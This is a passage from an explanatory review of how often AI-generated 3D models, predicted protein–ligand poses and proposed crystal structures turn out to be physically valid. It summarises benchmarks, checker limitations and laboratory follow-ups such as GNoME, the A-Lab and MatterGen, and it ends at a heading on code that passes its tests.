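A part with the right shape can still be too weak. *FabDreamer* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that AI-generated geometry frequently fails physical constraints, and cites a finding that only 26 per cent of AI-modified 3D models remain structurally viable. That figure comes from a much narrower experiment in *MechStyle* (Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues, 2025) than the citation suggests.

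Faruqi and colleagues took 30 popular models from Thingiverse, a website for sharing 3D-printable designs. All 30 were strong enough in their original form. X-Mesh, a program published in 2023, then restyled each one in six ways, following text prompts such as "brick", "cactus" and "crochet". X-Mesh edits the object's surface directly instead of writing a CAD program, repeatedly moving thousands of points in or out and recolouring them until the object matches the prompt.

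The researchers then simulated dropping each of the 180 restyled objects from 1.5 m onto a hard surface, assuming they were printed in PLA, a common plastic. An object failed if the stress at any point exceeded a limit. Only 46 of the 180 passed, or 25.6 per cent. The outcome depended on both the object and the style. A pen holder restyled as brick reached four times the stress at which PLA starts to deform permanently. The same pen holder passed in the "green" style, and a phone stand passed in the brick style.

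The paper's account of this experiment uses PLA's full yield stress, 45.6 megapascals, as the limit, but a later section sets the limit for the experiments at a fifth of that, about 9 megapascals. If the stricter limit produced the 26 per cent, some of the failed objects might survive a real fall, though the brick pen holder would fail under either limit.

MechStyle, the researchers' own system, runs the simulation during restyling and limits further changes where stress is high. Depending on the settings, between 80 and 100 per cent of the objects then passed, with no significant loss of style. Running the simulation after each of the 200 restyling steps would have taken more than 15 hours per object, so the system runs it only when the shape has changed enough to matter. These pass rates come from the same simulation that guided the restyling, and the paper reports no physical drop tests.

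The 26 per cent figure therefore reflects the failure of one restyling method that had no information about strength. It is not an estimate for parts that language models design from scratch, although those can fail physical requirements too. In PhyCAD, a study covered in a later section, frontier models rarely met limits on load and mass.

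## Do predicted molecular structures obey chemistry and physics?

Many drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand, and they call its position and shape in the pocket its pose. Measuring a pose usually requires growing a crystal of the protein with the ligand inside, which is slow and often fails. Docking programs instead predict the pose from a known structure of the protein.

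The usual score for a predicted pose is its root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) from the crystal structure. A prediction counts as correct if its RMSD is at most 2 ångströms (Å), somewhat more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023) describe this limit in *PoseBusters* as arbitrary but commonly used.

A pose within the limit can still be impossible. It may contain a steric clash, in which two atoms that share no bond sit closer together than their electron clouds allow. It may also have the wrong chirality, or handedness. A carbon atom with four different groups attached has two possible arrangements, which are mirror images of each other like a left and a right hand. Proteins are themselves handed, so one version may work as a drug while the other does nothing. Distances between atoms cannot tell the two apart, because a mirror image preserves every distance.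 A program can use a signed volume instead:

V = (r₁ − r₀) · [(r₂ − r₀) × (r₃ − r₀)].

Here r₀ is the position of the central atom, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the positions of three of its neighbours in a fixed order. The mirror image has a volume of the same magnitude but the opposite sign.

### What PoseBusters checks

The checker that Buttenschoen and colleagues wrote is also called PoseBusters. It has three groups of tests, and a pose is valid only if it passes all of them.

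The first group covers chemical identity and allows no tolerance. The pose must have the same formula, bonds and handedness as the molecule that the program was asked to dock, and the same arrangement of groups around each double bond. The second group concerns the ligand's own geometry, and the third its contact with the protein:

| Group | Test | A pose passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Ligand | Bond lengths and angles | They are at least 0.75 times the expected minimum and at most 1.25 times the expected maximum |
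| Ligand | Flatness of aromatic rings and carbon–carbon double bonds | Every atom is within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Ligand | Internal clashes | Unbonded atoms are more than 0.8 times the expected minimum distance apart |
| Ligand | Energy | It is at most 100 times the average for 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule |
| Contact | Distance to the protein | It exceeds 0.75 times the sum of the two atoms' van der Waals radii |
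| Contact | Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume is inside the protein, with all radii reduced by a fifth |

An atom's van der Waals radius is its effective radius when it is near atoms it is not bonded to. Carbon's is 1.7 Å, so a carbon atom in the ligand and one in the protein must be more than 2.55 Å apart, which is 0.75 times the sum of their radii. Similar tests cover cofactors, which are the metal ions and helper molecules that many proteins contain. For internal clashes, the paper gives a tolerance of 20 per cent in its list of tests but 30 per cent in the text.

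### Limits that measured structures pass

These limits are wide. A single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.54 Å long and varies little, but the test accepts anything from roughly 1.15 to 1.9 Å. Buttenschoen and colleagues chose the tolerances so that almost every crystal structure in their two test sets would pass. With a tolerance of 25 per cent, only one crystal ligand fails the bond length and angle tests.

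Buttenschoen and colleagues loosened the energy test for the same reason, raising the maximum ratio from 7 to 100. The limit of 7, from earlier work, accepts 95 per cent of the ligands in a large collection of crystal structures. Shao set the limits for room shapes in the same way. The limit of 100 rejects only one crystal ligand from each test set, so a failure is much stronger evidence of a real fault than a failed shape check is for a floor plan. However, the looser limit also lets some badly strained poses pass.

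Crystal structures contain errors too. In one earlier study, 81 of 305 high-quality complexes had steric clashes, which is why the overlap test needs a tolerance. When Buttenschoen and colleagues built the newer of their test sets, they dropped every structure with a reported clash, which cut the list at that stage from 1,706 to 1,256. This selection partly explains the near-perfect pass rate of the remaining crystal structures.

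### Accurate poses that cannot exist

The researchers tested five learned methods from 2021 to 2023 (DeepDock, EquiBind, TankBind, DiffDock and Uni-Mol) and two classical programs, AutoDock Vina and Gold. The classical programs search for the pose with the best score. They change the ligand's shape only by turning its rotatable bonds, and their scores penalise clashes.

Each method had to put ligands back into the proteins they came from. The Astex Diverse set, published in 2007, has 85 such complexes, and the learned methods had trained on most of them. The results are in per cent:

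| Method | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and valid | Valid share of accurate poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | 72 | 47 | 65 |
| Gold | 67 | 64 | 96 |
| TankBind | 59 | 6 | 10 |
| AutoDock Vina | 58 | 56 | 97 |
| Uni-Mol | 45 | 12 | 27 |

DiffDock was the best method when judged by RMSD alone, but it ranked below both classical programs once poses also had to pass the validity checks. One of its poses was only 1.6 Å from the crystal structure but overlapped with the protein. TankBind often got the handedness wrong, and Uni-Mol often got bond lengths wrong. Only these two methods generated bond lengths and angles themselves. The other five kept those of the starting molecule, so they could make fewer kinds of error.

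The second test set, the PoseBusters Benchmark set, has 308 complexes released since 2021 that the learned methods had not trained on. Vina produced an accurate and valid pose for 58 per cent of them, Gold for 55 per cent and DiffDock for 12 per cent. *TEMPL*, a paper on a simple method that copies poses from similar known complexes, lists success rates by RMSD alone of 60 per cent for Vina and 38 per cent for DiffDock, so almost all of Vina's accurate poses were valid, but less than a third of DiffDock's were. EquiBind, TankBind and Uni-Mol produced hardly any valid poses. On proteins unlike those in the training data, each learned method produced at most a handful of poses that were both accurate and valid.

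The comparison favoured the classical programs Vina and Gold over DiffDock, because they searched only a region centred on the correct location, while DiffDock had to search the whole protein. The larger search area can explain some of DiffDock's inaccurate poses, but not why so many of its accurate ones were invalid. Uni-Mol had an even smaller region to search than the classical programs. The 2024 journal version of *PoseBusters* keeps the main conclusion that no learned method yet outperformed the classical ones once poses also had to be valid.

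### What energy minimisation repaired

A force field is a formula for the energy of a set of atoms. The energy rises when a bond stretches, a ring buckles or two unbonded atoms come too close. Energy minimisation moves the atoms in small steps until the energy stops falling.

Buttenschoen and colleagues used a force field to minimise the energy of the predicted ligands in the newer test set while holding the protein fixed. This made many more poses valid for DiffDock, DeepDock, TankBind and Uni-Mol. In one Uni-Mol pose, minimisation flattened the rings and shortened an overlong bond, and the RMSD fell from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. They conclude that force fields contain physics that the learned methods lacked.

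Minimisation did not help Vina or Gold, and it could make a pose worse. One Vina pose had passed every check with an RMSD of 1.9 Å, but minimisation raised the RMSD to 2.2 Å, beyond the limit. DiffDock still performed worse than the classical programs after minimisation. Minimisation only moves atoms towards lower energy from where they start, so it cannot be expected to move a ligand from the wrong pocket to the right one. It also does not normally correct a wrong handedness, because the atoms would have to pass through a high-energy arrangement.

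### Co-folding with AlphaFold 3

Docking starts from a protein structure, while co-folding models predict the protein and the ligand together from the protein's amino acid sequence and a written formula for the ligand. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known co-folding model, AlphaFold 3, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of ligands in the PoseBusters Benchmark set within 2 Å without being given the pocket's location. Classical docking had therefore lost the lead in accuracy it held in 2023.

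AlphaFold 2 built proteins from units with fixed internal geometry, and its training penalised impossible chemistry. AlphaFold 3 instead generates the coordinates of every atom directly, which lets it handle almost any kind of molecule. Abramson and colleagues dropped the penalties because they expected the last, low-noise stages of denoising to teach the network correct local geometry. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, see a weakness in this approach. Like the generators discussed earlier, the model learns the rules only from examples, so a structure that is right overall can still have errors in its details.

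Abramson and colleagues generate structures from several random starting points, usually 25 structures in all, to get the chirality right and avoid slight clashes between protein and ligand. They then report the structure with the highest confidence score. The score includes a large penalty for clashes, which lowers a bad structure's rank but does not correct it.

How often AlphaFold 3 gets chirality wrong depends heavily on the type of molecule. *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* (Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues, 2026) cites an error rate of 4.4 per cent from AlphaFold 3's developers, and other studies that found rates of 30 to 40 per cent for small-molecule ligands and 51 per cent for D-peptides, which are short chains of mirror-image amino acids. Part of the gap may arise because the developers' rate is for the best of 25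 structures, while other users may generate only one.

Sugars are particularly hard to predict correctly because each ring has several chiral (handed) centres. A chain of three glucose units has 15 of them, and an error in any one makes the whole structure wrong. Luthfi and colleagues used AlphaFold 3 to generate 900 structures of 15 sugar chains, inspected them by hand, and found at least one error in 85.8 per cent. Most of the errors were in chirality, but 15.2 per cent of the structures had a double bond that should not exist, and a few had rings that were flat instead of puckered.

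That rate should not be taken as an estimate for ordinary use, because the 900 structures are variations on only 15 molecules, and in many of them the sugar was alone or next to an unrelated protein. AlphaFold 3 made fewer errors when the sugar's natural partner was present. With Boltz-1x, an openly available model that uses physical rules to steer generation, the share of faulty structures fell to 22.6 per cent and chirality errors to about 1 per cent. But 22.1 per cent of its structures had a badly formed sugar unit, compared with only 0.9 per cent of AlphaFold 3's.

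Naming every bond between the sugar units in AlphaFold 3's input removed all the chirality errors in the 13 chains that Luthfi and colleagues could test, but it also deleted an oxygen atom from the end of every chain.

### Validity rates in 2026

Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues (2026), in *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps*, ran the PoseBusters checks on several co-folding models. The test used 196 recent complexes, and the results are again in per cent:

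| Model | Valid, single pose | Valid and within 2 Å, single pose | Valid, best of five | Valid and within 2 Å, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 66.3 | 53.5 | 86.2 | 69.9 |
| Chai-1 | 71.2 | 49.5 | 90.3 | 63.3 |
| Boltz-1x | 93.7 | 62.2 | 95.9 | 66.3 |
| Boltz-2 | 67.9 | 50.1 | 79.1 | 58.2 |
| Pearl | 96.7 | 67.8 | 98.5 | 77.0 |

Boltz-2 is newer than Boltz-1x, but its predictions are less often valid because it was run without the steering. Pearl comes from Genesis Molecular AI, where several of the researchers work, and was trained on more recent structures than the other models were.

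The best-of-five columns are more useful for validity than for accuracy. As Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues point out, a program can test validity from the predicted coordinates alone, so a chemist can generate five poses and keep a valid one. Finding the most accurate of the five requires the crystal structure, which nobody has yet in practice.

Validity can be much lower for structures with several chains. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues used a different list of rules, which also covers overlaps between one protein chain and another. They counted a target as a success if at least one of five samples broke no rule:

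| Test set | Targets | Boltz-2 | OpenFold-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP15 | 66 | 69.7% | 81.8% |
| CASP16 | 52 | 53.8% | 69.2% |
| PoseBusters, single protein chain | 134 | 94.8% | 85.8% |
| PoseBusters, complexes | 164 | 50.0% | 58.5% |
| Boltz test set | 541 | 60.8% | 67.8% |

CASP is a regular contest in structure prediction. AlphaFold 3, the model that OpenFold-3 openly reproduces, produced no valid structure in five attempts for 26 per cent of the CASP15 targets.

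The two models in the table tend to break different rules. In the PoseBusters complexes, nearly all of Boltz-2's violations were overlaps, with 139 clashing pairs of chains and no chirality errors. OpenFold-3 had 65 clashing pairs but also 56 centres with the wrong handedness. A correction during the last denoising steps, covered in a later section, removed all of these faults with almost no change in accuracy, which suggests that most of them were small and local.

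### Pockets that should no longer hold the ligand

The checks so far concern geometry, so a ligand can pass all of them in a pocket where it would never bind. Masters and colleagues tested for this by changing the protein and seeing whether the predicted pose also changed.

They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the pocket hold it in place. The researchers picked the 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of the ATP and replaced them in three ways:

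- With glycine, which has no side chain, so the pocket loses its grip on the ligand.
- With phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-repelling rings fill the space.
- With an amino acid as different as possible from the original in polarity p and volume v.

For the last of these they used the Miyata distance between two amino acids,

d = √((Δp/σ_p)² + (Δv/σ_v)²),

where σ is the standard deviation of each difference. Aspartate, which is small and charged, became tryptophan, which is large and mostly water-repelling, at a distance of 4.88.

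With glycine in the binding pocket, AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all placed ATP in essentially the same position as in the original protein. With phenylalanine, two models still placed it entirely inside the pocket and the other two placed it nearby. Several of these structures had overlapping atoms. The training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that none of the models had trained on. Three models again kept nearly the same pose throughout, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein.

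The largest test covered 285 complexes but only one model, AlphaFold 3. When the protein was unaltered, 78 per cent of predictions with a confidence score above 80 were within 2 Å of the crystal pose. After the protein was altered, 42 to 52 per cent still were, depending on the type of change. So more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly stayed where they were.

Masters and colleagues simulated the motion of the altered CDK2 complexes to test whether ATP should have left the pocket. ATP was bound 61 per cent of the time in the original pocket, 42 per cent with glycine, and never with phenylalanine or the dissimilar amino acids. The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, but the other two results are much stronger evidence. They did not run such simulations for the 285 complexes, so some of those ligands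 may be able to stay bound.

Masters and colleagues also altered the ligand, adding methyl groups to glucose one at a time to block the hydrogen bonds that hold it in the pocket. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually as groups were added, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first. They consider Chai-1's response the expected one, but in their own simulation glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81 per cent of the time and detached only after the second was added.

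They conclude that the models place ligands by recognising patterns in the protein as a whole rather than by working out physical interactions. The input may be part of the reason. A co-folding model also receives related sequences and structures from databases, and a search using the protein with 11 changed amino acids would probably return the same ones as before.

### Is this a fair test?

Proteins with a pocket full of phenylalanine do not occur in nature, and structure databases record only complexes that formed. One could object that any learned model will fail so far from its training data, and that we can infer little about real proteins from that failure.

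Results on new but natural complexes give this reply some support. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on unpublished crystal structures of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 per cent of the ligands within 2 Å, Boltz-2 52 per cent and a classical docking program 41 per cent. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on ligands unlike any in its training data as on others. But the protein itself was not new, since public databases already held many structures of it. AlphaFold 3 also mostly missed the changes in the protein's shape that some ligands caused, predicting 4 of 19 cases of one such change and none of 20 cases of another.

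*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of GPCRs, a large group of cell-surface receptors that many drugs target. The complexes came from receptor families absent from the model's training data. Accuracy had no clear link to similarity to that data, but the median ligand RMSD was 3.45 Å, well above the usual limit. Boltz-2 did better, but mainly on the 73 complexes that were in its training set. On the other 180, the two models did not differ significantly.

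Boltz-1x also made an error on these natural receptors that resembles the one in the altered pockets. It often placed ligands in the receptor's main pocket when they actually bind away from it. Its confidence was low in those cases, which would have warned a careful user, whereas AlphaFold 3's confidence was high for many of the altered proteins.

The reply is therefore right that 42 to 52 per cent is not an error rate for everyday predictions, but it does not show that the models have learned the physics of binding. The simulation also used no examples of phenylalanine-filled pockets, and in it the ligand still left the pocket. The difference matters to a chemist who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding, although such mutations usually change one or two amino acids, and Masters and colleagues changed many more.

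In the GPCR study, Boltz-1x put 84 ligands in roughly the right place but in the wrong pose. For 45 of them, physics-based docking found a good pose among its top five. Most of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells the docking software.

### When the checker is wrong

PoseBusters also rejects some correct poses. Scarpellini and colleagues show accurate predictions in which the ligand binds to a metal ion and PoseBusters reports a clash, because it uses van der Waals radii for neutral atoms. With standard radii of 1.73 Å for magnesium and 1.52 Å for oxygen, the minimum allowed distance is 0.75 × (1.73 + 1.52) = 2.44 Å. But a magnesium ion attracts oxygen and normally holds it about 2.1 Å away, so a correct structure fails.

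Buttenschoen and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. Their distance test uses the smaller covalent radii for inorganic cofactors, so the magnesium example would pass. The remaining false alarms may come from ions that the software does not recognise as cofactors, or from other tests.

Scarpellini and colleagues do not count the false alarms, but their results for Boltz-1x on the PoseBusters complexes limit how many there could be. At most about 5 per cent of complexes failed the tests for distance and overlap between the ligand and its surroundings, and some of those failures may be real clashes. The most common failure, at 7.8 per cent, was a double bond that was not flat, which the researchers regard as a real fault. False clashes therefore cannot explain most of this model's failures, though they could matter more for proteins with metal ions.

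Luthfi and colleagues warn that PoseBusters could misjudge sugars, because its developers tested it mainly on other ligands. Luthfi and colleagues inspected their own structures by hand because they know of no reliable automatic checker for sugars.

False alarms matter when software discards every pose that fails. *EasyDock 1.3* (2026), a program for docking large collections of molecules, now includes the PoseBusters tests that need no crystal structure and lets users extract only the molecules that pass. If the target protein's pocket contains a metal ion, this filter could remove ligands that bind to the ion correctly.

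## Do the crystals that models propose exist?

A crystal is a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in all three directions. A generative model proposes one by giving the shape of the unit cell and the element and position of every atom in it. Chemists who predict a ligand's pose usually know that the ligand exists, but a proposed crystal may be a substance that nobody has made. Researchers first use a computer to check the distances between its atoms, its charges and its energy, and to compare it with known crystals, and then someone has to try to make it.

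### Distances and charges

The most widely used distance check passes a crystal if no two atoms are closer than 0.5 Å. That is less than the 0.74 Å between the atoms in a hydrogen molecule, which has one of the shortest bonds in chemistry. In table salt, neighbouring sodium and chlorine atoms are 2.82 Å apart. A salt crystal shrunk to a fifth of its size in every direction would still pass, because those atoms would be 0.56 Å apart. Its density would be about 270 grams per cubic centimetre, 12 times that of osmium, the densest element.

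*LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for crystal generators, sets a distance limit of 0.7 Å and a maximum density of 25 grams per cubic centimetre. Either would rule out the shrunken salt. But passing such checks is weak evidence that a crystal is stable. *Retaining intermediate element identities enables longer training to improve crystal discovery* (2026) compares ten models. All of them score 100 per cent on structural validity, but only 15.8 per cent of one model's crystals were stable, even by a lenient standard.

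The charge check tests whether the charges of the ions in a compound add up to zero, as basic chemistry requires. In iron oxide, Fe₂O₃, two iron ions with a charge of +3 balance three oxygen ions with a charge of −2. The usual software for this check, SMACT, rejects many accepted crystals. According to *A generative material transformer using Wyckoff representation* (2025), only 47.2 per cent of the structures in the Materials Project, a large public database, pass. Betala and colleagues found a pass rate of about 83 per cent for LeMat-Bulk, a collection of about 5 million structures.

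These pass rates cover computed crystals as well as measured ones, because both databases include both kinds. But Betala and colleagues confirm that many measured crystals fail too. The test works badly for alloys, whose atoms share electrons and have no fixed charges, and for elements that can take several charges. A more flexible version passes 94.3 per cent of LeMat-Bulk. When the benchmark used that version, 96.9 per cent of a sample of experimentally known materials passed all its validity checks.

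### Energy above the hull

A crystal with sensible distances and charges may still tend to break up into other substances. To test for this, researchers compute the crystal's energy and compare it with the lowest energy that the same atoms could have as a mixture of other known crystals. On a plot of energy against composition, these lowest energies form a boundary called the convex hull.

Suppose that elements A and B form a known compound AB with an energy of −0.60 electronvolts (eV) per atom, counting the pure elements as zero. A model proposes A₃B, with a computed energy of −0.25 eV per atom. The same four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, so half of them would be in AB:

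½ · 0 + ½ · (−0.60) = −0.30 eV per atom.

A₃B is therefore 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. It has a lower energy than the pure elements, but separating into A and AB would lower its energy further. Strictly, only crystals on or below the hull are stable. Many studies also accept crystals up to 0.1 eV per atom above it, because some materials in that range last indefinitely. Diamond, for example, lasts even though it has a slightly higher energy than graphite.

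The result depends on which competitors are in the database. If someone discovers A₂B with an energy of −0.48 eV per atom, A₃B could separate into A and A₂B. Three of every four atoms would be in A₂B, so the mixture would have an average energy of ¾ · (−0.48) = −0.36 eV per atom. A₃B would then be 0.11 eV per atom above the hull and fail even the lenient test, even though its own energy had not changed. Betala and colleagues saw this effect when they replaced a small reference set with LeMat-Bulk. The share of stable crystals from PLaID++, a language model trained with rewards for stability, fell from 27.2 to 6.4 per cent.

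An error of a few hundredths of an electronvolt in a crystal's energy can also change its label. Density functional theory, the standard method for calculating these energies, is an approximation to quantum mechanics, and benchmarks often replace it with faster machine-learned estimates.

### How many are stable, unique and novel?

Current benchmarks count the crystals that are stable, unlike the model's other outputs and absent from a reference database, all at once. Betala and colleagues tested 12 models this way, most of them on 2,500 crystals each. In the table, "near-stable" means above the hull by at most 0.1 eV per atom, and all figures are percentages of the crystals submitted:

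| Source | Novel | Stable | Stable, unique and novel | Near-stable | Near-stable, unique and novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 70.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 15.8 |
| PLaID++ | 24.2 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 67.6 | 7.8 |
| DiffCSP | 66.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 9.3 |
| Random enumeration | 94.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.8 | 14.1 |
| Known experimental materials | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 63.2 | 2.3 |

No model reached 1 per cent on the strict combined measure, but a crystal that fails it may still be possible. Only 2.2 per cent of the known materials count as stable here, and about a third are not even near-stable. A crystal that belongs on the hull ends up above it if its estimated energy is slightly too high. The benchmark also scores crystals as submitted, without energy minimisation. Adding that step raised the stable share for one model, ADiT, from 0.1 to 17.6 per cent.

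Random enumeration fills known structure types with random combinations of elements. It did almost as well as MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft, on the lenient combined measure. This comparison makes random enumeration look better than it is, because the method had already discarded crystals that a quick energy estimate placed too far above the hull.

The strict rates are also based on very few crystals, 22 for PLaID++ and two for MatterGen. The 2025 review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* recommends using at least 10,000 samples to compare stability rates.

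More recent papers report higher rates but use the lenient threshold. In November 2026, *Retaining intermediate element identities enables longer training to improve crystal discovery* reported a combined rate of 34.0 per cent for its best model and 23.8 per cent for MatterGen. The table's figure of 15.8 per cent for MatterGen comes from a different procedure. *Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* (2026) warns that the combined rate depends on the energy estimate, the reference database and the software that compares structures.

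Novelty is also overstated, because the standard comparison software counts a crystal as novel even if it copies a known structure with one element swapped for another (*Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, 2026). About 99 per cent of MatterGen's crystals with tetragonal or hexagonal symmetry, and all of its cubic crystals, had such a counterpart in the training data. These proposals may still be useful, since chemists have found many real compounds by substitution.

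### GNoME and atoms that share a site

In November 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that uses neural networks to pick promising crystals from a huge number of candidates. The company reported 2.2 million structures below the hull as then known and listed about 385,000 as stable, calling this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined some of the entries and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Their main objection was that many real crystals are disordered, meaning that two elements share a set of positions at random, while GNoME's calculations give every atom a definite position. In its proposed compound TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium occupy separate sites, although their ions have the same charge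 and almost the same size. If they mix, the compound has the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂.

Mixing is likely because it lowers the free energy. For two elements in equal shares, random mixing lowers it by kT ln 2 per shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, a common temperature for making such compounds, that is 0.076 eV. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are on such sites, so the reduction is about 0.03 eV per atom. Order survives only if it lowers the energy by more than that, which is improbable for two such similar ions. The hull calculation omits this term because it assumes absolute zero. An ordered crystal can therefore pass the distance, charge and energy checks even though the compound forms only as a disordered crystal that chemists already know.

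Ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, so it also shows up in statistics on symmetry types. The four most common types in GNoME's list cover about a third of it, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which records known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of the entries.

Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a corresponding known structure in the ICSD for each. With a sample this small, up to 26 per cent of the list, or about 100,000 entries, could still lack a known counterpart, by the calculation used earlier for tests without failures. Their other objections are that about 11 per cent of the entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, and that one compound, TbSmF₃₀, is far from charge balance, with +6 from the metals and −30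 from the fluorine.

They conceded that the overall compositions were credible and the approach was sound, and they expected the list to contain some novel compounds. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind stood by "all claims" in its paper. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) later compared GNoME structures with the ICSD and found 17 that laboratories had recently made. These matches show that some predictions were right, but they don't show what share.

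### The A-Lab and its diffraction patterns

Also in November 2023, a team in Berkeley reported results from the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders, measure the products and adjust the recipes. In 17 days the lab apparently made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. Software then adjusts a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. An AI agent handled this step, according to the supplement by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The agent had trained on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and was rewarded for improving the fit. Even when the fit is good, a different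 crystal could fit equally well.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reexamined the patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, 18 had very poor fits. Twenty-four showed no evidence of the atomic order that would distinguish them from known disordered compounds. Three were correctly identified but already known. Some products had more than one problem.

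Mg₃NiO₄ is their clearest example. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate sites, which should produce a peak near 21.1°. The measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same cubic structure, with unit cells 4.214 and 4.172 Å wide, and they mix in any proportion. For a random mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel, the expected width is

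¾ · 4.214 + ¼ · 4.172 = 4.2035 Å.

The A-Lab's product measured 4.2031 Å. It had the right composition but belonged to a series of mixtures that chemists had studied for decades.

For other products, the X-ray pattern cannot show whether the crystal is ordered or disordered. In Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, tin and antimony differ by one electron and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered and disordered versions produce nearly the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues argue that in such cases the known disordered compound is the better explanation, but they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and do not call their fits definitive.

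The A-Lab team replied formally in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) write that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 successes, classed four as inconclusive and removed one compound that had been in the training data. They also changed "novel materials" in the original paper's title to "inorganic materials". The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of many targets, often in disordered form.

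The two sides still count successes differently. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) say in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the revised figure of 36 out of 57 includes partly disordered versions of the targets. The figure therefore measures how often the A-Lab made something close to its target, not how often a predicted ordered crystal exists.

### MatterGen's test compound

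When MatterGen's developers published the model in 2025, they were already using software to look for matches between its ordered proposals and known disordered crystals. They had one proposal, TaCr₂O₆, made in a laboratory, and it formed with tantalum and chromium sharing sites.

Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, describes a reanalysis that assigns the product to a known family of mixed oxides. So the experiment confirmed neither the predicted order nor a new compound. A single experiment cannot show how often MatterGen's other proposals would fail this way.

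Models can also generate disorder directly. The model in *Dis-GEN* (2025), trained on ICSD crystals, can assign a site partly to one element and partly to another.

### Thirty-four predictions in the laboratory

Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list on or near the hull. The targets did not come from a single generator, but they had passed the same kind of energy test that benchmarks apply to generated crystals. The researchers melted the elements together in an electric arc and examined the products by X-ray diffraction:

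| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A lowest-energy predicted structure | 6 |
| Another ordered structure, slightly above the hull | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other substances | 11 |
| Unidentified products, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Three of the eight ordered compounds in the first two rows were already known. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new. Three of the ten disordered results are uncertain, because the measurements fit an ordered crystal equally well. A different synthesis method might produce some of the missing compounds.

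Of the 31 target compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge, two databases differed by about 0.1 eV per atom, equal to the lenient threshold.

Chemists have done much better within a narrow, well-understood family of compounds. In an earlier study that Di Gianluca and colleagues describe, 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed with the expected order. The researchers had favoured compounds far below the hull.

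Di Gianluca and colleagues also looked for signs that could have predicted their results. Eleven targets were below the hull in one of the databases, had a low estimated risk of disorder and were stable against small vibrations of their atoms. Eight of these formed ordered compounds, and none of the other 23 targets did. They identified this combination after seeing the outcomes, so its success rate on new targets could be lower.

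## What can be wrong with code that passes its tests?

Someone has to make a proposed crystal to find out whether it exists, but a programmer can test a generated program by running it. Each run covers only one input, though, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could test. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 10²² years.

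### A function that passes three tests

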